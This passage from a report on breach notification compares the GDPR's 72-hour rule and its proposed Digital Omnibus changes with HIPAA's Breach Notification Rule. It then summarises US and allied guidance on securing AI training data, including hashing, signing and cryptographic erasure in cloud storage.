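These duties may soon become lighter. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only when the risk is high, as part of its Digital Omnibus package (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate the final text (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). The 72-hour rule still applies,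 as no obligation had changed as of November 2026 (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026).

### Notification under HIPAA

The United States has no single breach law for all companies. A health insurer, for example, is subject to the Breach Notification Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA. The rule covers health information that isn't protected by methods such as strong encryption. Encryption gives no protection if the store decrypts the files for the intruder.

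Under the rule, an impermissible use or disclosure counts as a breach unless the insurer shows a low probability that the information has been compromised. It must assess at least four factors: what the information was, who obtained it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the insurer has reduced the risk. Read logs are direct evidence on the third factor. The insurer has the burden of proof, so missing logs count against it.

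| | GDPR | HIPAA rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the authority | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk is unlikely | For 500 people or more, at the same time as the individuals; for fewer, within 60 days of the end of the calendar year |
| Tell the people | Without undue delay, if the risk is high | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| Tell the media | Only as a substitute for individual messages | If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state |

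HIPAA's 60-day period for notifying customers starts when an insurer discovers the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The 60 days are an upper limit, so an insurer that is ready to write to its customers after ten days can't wait any longer. HIPAA makes an exception for employees who open a record by mistake, in good faith and within the scope of their authority, provided they don't misuse it. State breach laws may also apply, and some have shorter deadlines.

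### Official guidance on AI data

In May 2025, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the guidance is mainly for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Most of its advice would also suit the insurer.

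The NSA's guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends ten practices, including tracking where data came from, checking hashes, signing each revision, encrypting data and repeating risk assessments. It also says an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, which is especially useful advice for a shared bucket. The insurer's prompt logs and detailed test results would then be as restricted as the medical notes they quote.

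Two of the practices need adapting. The guidance recommends a signed, append-only record of changes to data. If that record contained the data itself, the insurer couldn't delete a customer's letter from it, so the record should hold hashes and random IDs instead. The advice on deletion is about physical drives, which a cloud customer never handles. One of the methods it lists, cryptographic erasure, can work in a bucket, because destroying the encryption key makes the files unreadable, but it is practical only if the files to be deleted have their own key.

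The guidance examines three risks in depth: the data supply chain, maliciously altered data and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system receives). All three mainly concern whether the data is trustworthy. Access control gets one short paragraph, so the guidance is a weak basis for judging who can read a store.

No later document appears to have replaced it, but several add to it:

- In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on adopting AI agents, written with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the first from these five countries on that subject.
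- The NSA has also posted a joint information sheet on the supply chain of AI systems. TechInformed lists training data and models among the six components it covers and notes that companies can use it to draw up questions for vendors.
- In October 2026, the NSA, CISA and the standards institute NIST published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.
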